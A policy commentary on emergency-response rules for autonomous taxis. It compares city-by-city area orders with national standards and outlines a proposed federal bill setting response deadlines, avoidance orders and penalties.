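The companies have a good argument, because a taxi may cross several city boundaries in one trip, and every difference in the rules is something else to program and test. The rules already vary considerably, and Trefz and colleagues' appendix covers those on plans for emergency crews in 13 US states besides Texas. Separate technical systems would be worse. If seven companies each had to build a different connection for area orders in 15 cities, they would need 105 connections. With a common format, each company and each city would need only one, or 22 in all. Companies also worry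 that a city could use repeated area orders to ban a service that the state has allowed.

Cities reply that they run the fire engines and ambulances, and that they can't wait for a standard planned for 2029. A federal office also can't know which street a fire chief needs in the next two minutes. But San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief have backed a bill in Congress, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, that would create some national rules.

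The bill, introduced in July by Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, would require companies to:

- run a 24-hour emergency line with a 30-second response standard, starting within 90 days of the law's passage;
- obey orders to avoid an area within two minutes, for up to 72 hours;
- give every emergency agency where they operate a guide to their vehicles, and update it within five days of an important change.

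NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for how the cars support emergency crews, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. The July letter included no such deadlines or penalties.

The bill suggests a way to avoid much of the argument, because a national rule can set the format, deadlines and penalties while local officials decide when to use it. Companies wouldn't need dozens of different systems, and the people at the fire would still make the decision. The 72-hour limit also helps prevent an order from becoming a permanent ban, but a large wildfire can last longer, so officials would need a way to renew an order. They should have to publish the reason for each order, which would make misuse easier to spot.

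The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* described separate federal legislation as unlikely in the current session of Congress, partly because neither party has a settled position on whether federal law should take precedence over state law, or on how driverless vehicles will affect jobs. Until Congress acts, the override available to a fire crew will depend on state law.
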